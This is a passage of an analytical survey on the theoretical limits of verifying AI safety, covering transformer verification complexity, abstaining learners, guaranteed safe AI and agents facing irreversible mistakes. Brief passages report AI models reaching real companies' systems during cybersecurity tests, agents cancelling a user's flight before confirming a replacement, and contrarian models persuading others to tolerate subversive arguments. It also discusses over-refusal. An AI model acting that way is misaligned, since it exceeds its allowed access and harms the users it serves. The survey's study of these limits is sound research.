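Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, are even harder to check. Their central mechanism, attention, looks up information from other positions in the text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type in which each lookup retrieves information from the single best-matching position. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, whether or not P equals NP. If "accepts" means "does something harmful", the problem is to decide whether the system is ever harmful.

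The proof uses a transformer that accepts only correct records of another machine's computation. Each row of the record shows the machine's memory at one moment. Each memory cell has an N-digit binary address, so a row contains 2ᴺ cells. To check that a row follows from the previous one, the transformer looks up the most recent earlier cell with the same address. A fairly small transformer can therefore check a computation that uses an exponentially large memory. If the machine counts through every number its memory can hold, the shortest record the transformer accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols.

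For N = 10, this is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so the only input that makes such a transformer "unsafe" could be one too long for anyone to write down. Real systems limit the length of their input. With a limit of a million symbols, any harmful input is short enough to write out and check by running the model. This puts the question back in NP, which is still hard but far below EXPSPACE.

The same paper shows that deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete. This matters to a developer who wants to replace an approved model with a compressed version. Certain restrictions on how attention chooses a position reduce the difficulty somewhat. However, a related result from 2026 shows that verification is undecidable for some transformers whose numerical precision has no fixed limit.

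These results show that no method is fast for every network, but they don't show that the networks developers train are hard to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether training can produce such compact transformers. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode huge counters and may therefore be easier to verify. They note that current verification tools work for simpler networks but mostly cannot yet handle transformers.

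### Soundness, generality and tractability

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines several of these limits into a trilemma. As before, a sound verifier passes only aligned systems. A general one passes every aligned system and covers every possible input, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only as a power of the system's size. Agarwal claims that a verifier can have any two of these properties but never all three, and gives a procedure for each pair:

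- To be sound and general, a verifier can divide all possible inputs into regions where a ReLU network is linear and check every region, which may take exponentially long.
- To be sound and tractable, it can check a network of fixed size over a limited range of inputs.
- To be general and tractable, it can score any system with a learned reward model and pass those above a threshold, including some that are not aligned.

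Two of these procedures don't quite do what Agarwal claims. Checking within a limited range is also NP-complete, as the paper states elsewhere, and fixing the network's size removes the growth that tractability is about. A better example is a method that computes a rough range for each neuron in turn and passes the network only if the final range is acceptable. This is fast and sound but rejects some safe networks. If a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, its output is always 0, but the method treats the two terms as independent and establishes only that the output lies between −1 and 1. The reward model isn't general in Agarwal's sense either, because it may give an aligned system a low score. A verifier that passes every system would be general and tractable, but useless because it would also pass unsafe ones.

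The proof has more serious problems. According to one lemma, two networks can behave identically on every input and yet differ in alignment. A developer can produce identically behaving networks by, for instance, swapping two neurons along with their connections, which changes the internal layout but not the output. As evidence that such networks may differ in alignment, Agarwal cites the CoinRun agent and other cases of goal misgeneralisation. But those systems matched well-behaved ones only on the training data and behaved differently elsewhere. Two networks that match on every input also match after any distribution shift, so the evidence does not support the lemma.

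Systems that behave identically could still differ in one relevant way. If a developer doubles a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the output stays the same, but further training may change the original and modified versions differently. That difference would matter for a criterion about how systems respond to retraining, but Agarwal analyses a different criterion.

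The main theorem also requires alignment to depend only on what a network computes and to differ between some networks that compute the same thing. These two conditions contradict each other, so the theorem as stated does not apply to any property.

Another lemma assumes that a fast verifier can only sample a system's behaviour. Two systems could then agree on every sampled input and differ elsewhere, much as in the no-free-lunch proofs. This limits an outside tester who can only send inputs to a model, but a developer can also read the weights. For example, if a network computes −1 − ReLU(x), the formula alone shows that the output never exceeds −1 for any input.

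A simpler form of the trilemma's conclusion still holds. A verifier with all three properties would quickly solve an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks and an undecidable one for systems that can run any program. Agarwal's claim that there are three independent barriers does not hold. The practical choice is usually to give up some generality by rejecting some safe systems, which sacrifices usefulness instead of safety.

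### Systems that rewrite themselves

Melo and colleagues' solution requires the system to stay within the checked design. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a generally intelligent system may modify itself into some other finite machine, so a certificate would have to cover every such machine. The preprint relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list every logical sentence that is true in all finite structures.

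The theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. A finite grid with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell can record any computation that halts. For every program P, there is a sentence stating that the grid records a complete halting run of P. If P never halts, this sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually list this negation for every program that never halts. We could then solve the halting problem by running P alongside the algorithm until either P halted or the negation appeared in the list.

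This is a good reason not to expect one procedure to settle every question about machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite machine, the case Melo and colleagues need, is decidable, though often intractable. The disagreement is therefore about self-modification. The preprint applies Rice's theorem to the rule a system uses to rewrite itself, and shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether the system will still be safe after its next rewrite. It concludes that a system can be given lasting certification only if it has stopped changing its behaviour.

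A system that keeps changing itself can sometimes still be proved safe. Suppose a program prints the number 1, then rewrites itself to print 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a two-line proof shows that it never prints a negative number. A designer can do something similar with a more capable system by letting it install only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some safe systems have no such proof. The designer would have to reject changes that lead to those systems, which limits how the system can improve but keeps it safe.

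The preprint also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be equally general and would itself need a supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because a small fixed program can confirm that each step of a proof follows the rules, even when finding the proof takes great intelligence. The checker must remain outside the part of the system that can rewrite itself.

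### From undecidability to a population of diverse systems

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. They conclude that society should encourage many competing AI agents with different goals, so that none becomes dominant. But undecidability means only that no procedure gives the right answer for every system. A particular system may still be aligned, just as some programs halt even though the halting problem is undecidable.

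The experiments consisted of ten ethical debates in each of two settings, with 1,029 comments in total. In one setting, a human tried to provoke proprietary chatbots. In the other, two open models instructed to be contrarian argued with other open models. The open models changed their opinions more often and covered a wider range of ideas, which the paper interprets as resilience. The experiments measured what the models wrote, not whether diversity prevented harm. The contrarians also persuaded other models to accept or tolerate subversive arguments. Because the provocateurs differed between the two settings, the results don't show that openness caused the greater variety.

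*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the work, makes the case for diversity more explicitly. It argues that the probability of all agents being harmful at once falls exponentially with their number, provided they are independent. If each of ten independent agents has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that all ten are harmful is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is harmful is about 65%.

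Diversity therefore helps when disaster requires every system to fail, as with an aircraft's backup systems, or when the harmless agents can stop a harmful one in time. It makes things worse when a single agent can do the damage. It is also doubtful that models trained on similar data fail independently. If a shared flaw has a 5% chance of making all ten agents fail, the chance that they fail together is at least 5%, not one in ten billion.

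### A world model, a specification and a proof

Another response to undecidability is to seek proofs about specially designed systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues named this approach "guaranteed safe AI" in a 2024 paper. In their framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves a bound on the probability that it does. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme to develop the idea the same year. Melo and colleagues see their argument as support for an earlier, similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also helped to write the 2024 paper.

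In 2024, producing the proofs looked like a major obstacle because formal verification needed scarce experts and a lot of time. By late 2026, AI systems regularly write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Checking a proof doesn't require trusting the AI that wrote it, so even a misaligned system could do this work, as long as the checker is correct and people have stated the theorem properly.

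One bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a network has no bad inputs. If NP differs from coNP (the class of problems where "no" answers are quick to check), as most complexity theorists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system, so a better prover would not find one. It will therefore often be easier to have an AI write an ordinary program together with its proof, or to put a proven filter around a network, than to prove something about the network itself.

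Writing the specification remains hard wherever harm depends on what people want. Doctors largely agree on a ventilator's pressure limits, which fit on a page, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmless advice. The results on inferring preferences show that a system cannot obtain one from people's behaviour alone. Easier proofs can make a poor specification more dangerous, because an AI that searches for any plan satisfying the specification may find one that its writers would have rejected.

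The world model is probably the harder part for systems that act among people and physical objects. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion within the world model, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. The overall bound is then just over 1%, and a stronger proof would barely lower it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a proof that the AI models could not harm outsiders might well have assumed that they had no internet access. That assumption was false, so even a valid proof would not have stopped the AI models from reaching real companies' systems.

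Both parts are much easier inside a computer. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly needs only an account of what sorting means and how the processor works, and chip makers already verify arithmetic circuits on a similar basis. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore a realistic goal for much software and for machines in controlled surroundings. A single criterion for every cognitive task would need a world model that covers all those tasks, which faster provers do not provide.

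## Refusing to act when unsure

A system that refuses every request is fail-safe on every task where refusal is harmless. It needs no training data and no account of what people want, and distribution shift cannot affect it, but it is useless. The important question is therefore how often a system must abstain to be safe, whether by declining to answer or act or by handing the decision to a person.

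### No wrong answers and a limited number of "don't knows"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a kind of learning in which the learner abstains instead of making errors. It receives one situation at a time and either predicts the label or answers "don't know", in which case it is told the correct label. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must never predict wrongly and must keep the number of "don't knows" within a bound fixed in advance. An adversary may choose the situations, so the guarantee holds under any distribution shift, provided the correct rule stays the same and belongs to the hypothesis class.

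Suppose the warehouse robot now detects ten yes-or-no features, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and its designers know that one of 20 candidate rules is correct. The robot keeps a list of the rules that fit everything it has seen. If all the rules on the list give the same answer for a new situation, the robot uses that answer, which must be right because the correct rule is on the list. If their answers differ, it says "don't know", and the supervisor's reply eliminates at least one rule. The robot can abstain at most 19 times, because by then only the correct rule is left.

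If the designers know nothing about the rule, all 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of labelling the situations are candidates. Any situation the robot has not seen is safe under half of the remaining candidates and unsafe under the other half, so the robot has to abstain. It can only memorise the answers, which may take 1,024 abstentions. With 300 features it would abstain practically every time. The no-free-lunch limit applies here too, but it now makes the robot less useful instead of causing errors.

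Between these extremes, the number of abstentions needed depends on the form of the rule. In an example from Li and colleagues, one of a bar's n regulars starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. An owner who wants to predict fights has n(n − 1) possible pairs to consider. With 20 regulars there are 380 pairs, so 379 abstentions are enough, although more than a million different groups could turn up.

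Other simple rules require far more abstentions. Suppose a situation is safe only if certain features are all present, but the robot doesn't know which. A robot that may make mistakes can guess "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain, and it will be wrong at most n + 1 times for n features. A robot that must never be wrong in either direction may need on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² abstentions, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. The extra caution is pointless here, because the guessing robot's only mistakes are unnecessary stops. But if the features make a situation *dangerous* when they are all present, the same strategy means guessing "safe" when uncertain, and those mistakes can injure people.

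### The price of zero error

A learner that takes its examples from a fixed distribution can learn in advance, without a supervisor answering questions during use. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies selective classifiers in this setting. A selective classifier consists of a rule and a second function that determines when the rule is used. Its coverage is the probability that it gives an answer.

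Their method uses the same test as the robot and answers only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. If the correct rule is in the class, every answer it gives is correct. No other method with this guarantee can answer in more situations, because where two fitting rules disagree, any answer contradicts at least one of them, and that rule might be the correct one.

For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new situations that the classifier refuses is at most

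(1/m) × [0.69 × N + ln(1/δ)],

where m is the number of examples and N is the number of rules or the number of possible situations, whichever is smaller. For 20 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it refuses at most 1.7%.

The bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of rules, whereas for ordinary learning it grows only with the logarithm. With a million rules, about 17,000 examples are enough to choose one with an error below 0.1%, but the bound requires about 693 million to make no errors and refuse at most 0.1% of situations.

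El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the worst case is about this bad. Suppose exactly one of a million equally common situations is dangerous. Each safe example rules out at most one situation. After 17,000 safe examples, any of the 983,000 or more unseen situations could be the dangerous one, so the classifier refuses them all. An ordinary learner that guessed that any one of them was the dangerous one would be wrong about at most two situations in a million, though whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of those errors.

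With infinitely many possible rules, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider situations described by two measurements, with rules that separate safe from unsafe by a straight line. If the situations lie on two facing arcs, then for almost every new point there is a line that fits all the examples but puts the point on the wrong side, so the classifier refuses everything it has not seen. This resembles the disc-rim example for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Less awkward distributions give much better results. For example, if the situations come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the refusal rate falls towards zero as the number of examples grows.

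All these results assume that the class contains a perfect rule. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops this assumption and shows that, under some conditions, a learner that may abstain can do so less and less often and still match the best rule in the class on the situations it answers, so it also repeats that rule's errors there.

### Arbitrary inputs after training

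The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation showed that an ordinary learner has no general guarantee when the situations in use differ from those in training. Those theorems assume that the learner must answer on every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the learner to refuse, and obtains a guarantee for any pair of training and use distributions.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from use. It works as follows:

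1. Choose a rule h that fits the training labels.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the examples from use, counting only those not yet refused.
3. If there is such a rule, refuse every situation on which it disagrees with h, and repeat step 2. If there isn't, stop.

Each round refuses more than a share ε of the examples from use, so the algorithm stops after at most 1/ε rounds.

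Suppose a machine's training data cover speeds from 0 to 50 evenly, all of them safe, but in use it runs at speeds from 0 to 100. The learner chooses among rules of the form "safe below speed t" and starts with "always safe". The rule "safe below 51" fits the training data equally well but gives a different answer for nearly half the speeds in use. Rejectron looks for rules like this and refuses to classify speeds above their thresholds, until it accepts only the speeds covered in training and a narrow range just above 50.

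The proof that errors are rare assumes that the correct rule is in the class. The correct rule agrees with h on all the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted examples from use, the correct rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would not have stopped. Unnecessary refusals are also rare, because Rejectron never refuses a training example, and with enough data it also accepts nearly all new situations like those in training.

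For a class of VC dimension d, n labelled examples and n unlabelled ones, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

If Rejectron runs with ε = ε*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, it answers wrongly in at most a fraction 2ε* of situations in use and refuses at most a fraction ε* of situations drawn from the training distribution. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, these limits are 6.8% and 3.4%. Lowering the error limit to 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion examples of each kind. A better algorithm could not improve much on this in the worst case, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any learner, the error and refusal rates can add up to at least a constant multiple of √(d/n).

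The refusal bound covers the training distribution because no useful bound can hold for every distribution in use. If the machine ran only at speeds above 51, Rejectron should refuse nearly everything. The share it refuses in use is at most the share it refuses in training plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of situations. For the machine that runs at 0 to 100, this distance is 50%. If the two distributions don't overlap, it is 100%, and the learner can refuse everything without violating the theorem.

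Rejectron does not contradict the limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it can accept an unfamiliar input whenever the rules that fit the data give the same answer for it. This makes it depend heavily on the class of rules. In the example of a machine trained on odd-numbered speed settings and used on even ones, the threshold rules that fit the data give the same answer for almost every even setting. Rejectron would therefore accept those settings, even if all the even settings were dangerous. It also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, so it gives no protection in the red-label example. And if the best rule in the class has a small error η both in training and in use, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below the order of √η, which is about 10% when η is 1%, up to a constant factor.

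The unlabelled examples are essential. An attacker who finds one image that fools a spam filter can send it thousands of times, and each copy looks ordinary on its own. A learner whose refusal rule is already fixed will keep making the same mistake, whereas Rejectron can detect the unusual cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of a related algorithm on handwritten letters. After training on lower-case letters, it had high accuracy on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and most of the letters it refused were capitals. However, the system needs a batch of inputs before it can decide which to refuse. A content filter can review yesterday's images, but a system that must respond to the first unusual input has no batch to examine.

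### Accepting or rejecting a whole new setting

Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples, a task that is intractable for many simple classes of rules. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives faster algorithms by letting the learner reject a new setting as a whole. If the learner accepts, its error in the new setting must be at most ε. If the inputs follow the same distribution as in training, it must accept. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A hospital could use such a test before installing a scan-reading system at a second site.

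One of their algorithms rejects the new setting if any of its moments, such as the average of a measurement or of a product of measurements, differs noticeably from training. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts from the polynomial's sign. This works when every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials whose squared difference is small on average in training. That average depends only on the moments, so if the moments match, it is also small in the new setting, and the rule stays close to both polynomials there on average.

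The method makes no assumption about the new setting, but it needs the training inputs to follow a known, regular distribution, such as a Gaussian. For some classes, every method of this kind needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features, even though ordinary learning is faster. A learner can also easily satisfy the guarantee by being overcautious, because it may reject a setting that differs only slightly from training.

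Later work has removed some of these limitations. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficiently checkable guarantees to neural networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) returns to refusing individual inputs. Its method repeatedly finds a region that is much more common in use than in training, as measured by polynomials weighted by the learned rule, and refuses the inputs in it. This speeds up learning for rules such as "unsafe if a person is near and the load is heavy, or if the floor is wet and the robot is moving fast". For a rule with s such combinations, drawn from d yes-or-no features, the exponent of d in the running time falls from roughly √s to about (log s)². The paper also covers a stricter form of testing, in which the learner must accept any setting whose inputs are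 close to those in training.

Without assumptions about the training inputs, rejecting whole settings is no easier than refusing single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a learner that rejects whole settings into one that refuses single inputs. Whenever the original learner rejects a setting, it has found a difference between training and use. The conversion uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the original learner accepts, and its predictions are reliable. Other regions contain almost only inputs from use, and the new learner refuses those. Inputs from use rarely fall in the remaining regions. So even straight-line rules are probably intractable without assumptions about the training inputs. They become tractable if the learner can ask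 for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new setting.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the error bound. The earlier bound had three terms: the training error, the difference between the inputs, and λ, the combined error of the best shared rule. Stavropoulos trains the system so that, on the training data, it disagrees with each rule in the class at most slightly more often than that rule errs. This removes the training-error term but leaves λ. In the warehouse example, the bound would fall from 6% to 5% if the measured difference between the inputs stayed at 3%.

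### Right on average or right for each patient

Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach a reliable margin of error to any model, including a neural network that nobody understands. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor predicting how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor fits a model on some patients and measures its errors on, say, 99 others. If the 95th smallest of those errors is 6 mmHg, the doctor predicts that the next patient's drop will be within 6 mmHg of the model's estimate.

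The next patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred errors, so with probability at least 95% it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. This holds for any model and any distribution, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the others.

The 95% is an average over patients. If people under 25 make up 5% of the population, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues explain that, for continuous measurements and without further assumptions, any method that gives such a guarantee is useless because its ranges must have infinite expected length.

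The reason is easiest to see when the prediction is "safe", "unsafe" or "either", where "either" amounts to abstaining. For a patient whose exact measurements are not in the data, the treatment might be safe for everyone in a tiny region around those measurements, or unsafe for everyone in it. If the region is small enough, the data will almost certainly contain nobody from it and will look the same in both cases. The method must therefore include "safe" in its answer at least 95% of the time and "unsafe" at least 95% of the time, which is possible only if it answers "either" at least 90% of the time for practically every patient.

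Weakening the requirement doesn't help much. Suppose the doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however oddly the group is defined. A method with 99.5% average coverage achieves this, because even if all its errors fell on one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, so the ranges are usually very wide. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited family of groups chosen in advance, such as patients similar in age and symptoms. Choosing that family requires knowledge of the task, as choosing a hypothesis class does.

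### How well language models abstain

Language models have no list of candidate rules to compare, so developers rely on training and instructions to make them abstain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents that use software tools. Each of the 263 tests was a pair of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. An agent scored only if it got both right, so always acting or always refusing would score 0%, and deciding at random would average at most 25%.

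The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. A model's ability to complete tasks was largely unrelated to its ability to recognise when it should not act. The tests date from the first half of 2026 and do not include the strongest models released since.

Refusing too much is the opposite failure, and developers have made more progress on it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six production models in August 2026 on the classic over-refusal tests, which use harmless requests that look dangerous, and found them close to saturated. The two results are compatible because recognising that a question about how to "kill" a computer process is harmless is a narrower skill than noticing a missing detail halfway through a task.

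A universal criterion would probably need a model to adjust its caution to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether open models do this when told how wrong answers will be scored. Under a typical rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering beats abstaining on average only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. On a set of factual questions, four models scored worse than a system that always abstained, at both t = 0.75 and t = 0.9.

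The models abstained more when the instructions specified a reply to use for abstaining. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the average abstention rate was 91% with that line and 20% without it. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 had little effect. The rate hardly changed with the line and fell by 5.5 percentage points without it. A model that abstains often may therefore be responding to the format of the instructions rather than to the risk. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that language models still abstain poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question, and that fine-tuning can make them worse at it.

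### When refusal does harm

In this section's theorems, a refusal reduces usefulness but is never a safety failure. Suppose instead that refusing causes harm r, a wrong action causes harm h, a right action causes none, and the action is wrong with probability p. The expected harm of acting is p × h, so refusing is safer only when r is less than p × h. If r is zero, refusing is never the more harmful choice. Otherwise, finding the safer choice requires comparing p with the ratio r/h, which differs from task to task.

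In emergency medicine, r can be as large as h. For example, suppose a poisoned patient will die within ten minutes without the right antidote. A system is 70% sure which of two antidotes is right, there is time to give only one, and the wrong one does nothing. Giving the likelier antidote has a 70% chance of saving the patient. A "knows what it knows" learner would answer "don't know" to avoid a wrong answer, and the patient would die. Handing the decision to a doctor is a good solution if one can take over in two minutes, but if the doctor needs twenty, the patient would still die.

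The criterion "hand the decision to a person whenever the estimated chance of harm exceeds one in a thousand" fails here because every option, including the handover, exceeds the limit. Raising the limit to 30% would let the system treat this patient, but would also let it prescribe a drug with a 30% chance of serious side effects for a mild rash.

The harm of refusing can also change during a task. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some models cancelled the original flight, found that no suitable seat was available, and only then reported the problem, which left the user without a flight. If they had stopped before cancelling, the user would have kept the original flight.

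Refusals may also mostly affect the same group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data leave out part of the population, and give the example of face classifiers that are much less accurate on dark-skinned faces. If a hospital's system learned mainly from light-skinned patients, it might refuse to assess many dark-skinned patients. It would make few diagnostic errors, but the patients it turned away would wait longer for treatment.

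## Acting where mistakes cannot be undone

A system that sorts pictures can mislabel one, learn the right label and move on, but a system that acts also changes the situations it meets later, sometimes permanently. A robot that rolls down a staircase to see what is at the bottom may never be able to use what it learns. Some of the abstaining learners in the previous section had a supervisor who gave the right answer whenever they said "don't know", but an agent that learns only by trying things has no such help.

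### Two actions and no way back

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward for ever (Heaven) and the other to low reward for ever (Hell), and has no evidence about which is which. As with the valve, choosing at random doesn't help, because in one of the two possible arrangements the agent still ends up in Hell at least half the time. More experience doesn't help either, because nothing the agent does after its first action can change its reward.

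Most reinforcement learning theory rules out irreversible mistakes by assuming either that somebody resets the agent to its starting point from time to time or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Everitt and colleagues relied on the second assumption for their guarantee about unreliable rewards. Some theorists instead compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

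### What it costs to become optimal everywhere

Even that lenient standard is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal". In every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation.

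Their theorem has one condition on the real environment, called No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's prospects must never approach receiving a reward of 1 for ever. Under this condition, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible once the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can normally destroy itself.

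For the proof, suppose the agent keeps arriving at the top of a staircase but only ever rolls forward seven times. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the eighth attempt and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent never makes an eighth attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it passes up the maximum reward every time it reaches the stairs, so it isn't optimal there. That contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment. The agent must therefore roll forward infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 0.005%, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

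The same argument applies to any harm the agent could do to people, but it sets no limit on when the harm occurs, which might be only after an extremely long time. Designers can also make an event inaccessible from the start, for example by bolting a robot to the floor inside a cage.

An agent can give up on being optimal everywhere. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a sure reward of ½ and a button that gives a reward of 0 before some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the button will never give a reward. Pressing it early is worthwhile, but if the agent presses at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward falls to one in 103, which is too low to justify giving up more sure rewards. If the button starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent may never find out. One of the three researchers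 sensibly accepted the same kind of ignorance as a child, when he wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly.

The theorem therefore rules out a criterion that requires eventual optimality in every computable environment, but it does not show that every learning agent ends in disaster.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for help need not discover every danger for itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models each action as having some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them, but it can ask a mentor which action the mentor would take.

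The first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero as the run gets longer, the agent's worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor never causes one.

Suppose the agent meets situations numbered between 0 and 1, spread evenly over 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises to one in 20,000 at the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in any other. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in those about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of one in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

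The construction uses a different environment for each run length, with more sections for longer runs. In any one environment, an agent that knew where the sections were could ask once in each section and then stop. The theorem rules out a uniform guarantee across all the environments.

The positive theorem applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. Under these conditions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero as the run gets longer, and so does the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor.

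The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but before acting it checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby situation. If not, it asks the mentor.

This check is useful because of an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, copying in situation x what the mentor did in situation x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the check limits how much risk each one adds. For example, forty mistakes that each add a risk of at most one in 100,000 add at most one in 2,500 altogether.

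The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues gives the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. The two spots probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded size as an ordinary length would violate the assumption, and a better one would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, but it must measure the distance from each new situation to earlier ones without error. That amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is impossible in general.

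The same paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It scores the agent against a mentor run separately from the same starting point, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven scores very badly. An agent can lose at most the reward of the whole run to a catastrophe, so if the total chance of catastrophe falls to zero as runs get longer, the average loss per step does too. With n measurements per situation, the bound on questions for a run of T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The agent becomes self-sufficient, but very slowly in any realistic setting.

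Plaut argues in a research agenda that designers cannot fix a "universally correct" reward function in advance, because distribution shift is inevitable in general settings. Agents should therefore act cautiously when they detect a shift, which is good advice wherever a cautious action exists.

### Learning alone, with a safe way out

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without a mentor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always earns 0. The policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. One attempt at distance d from the most familiar situation can therefore lose at most L × d.

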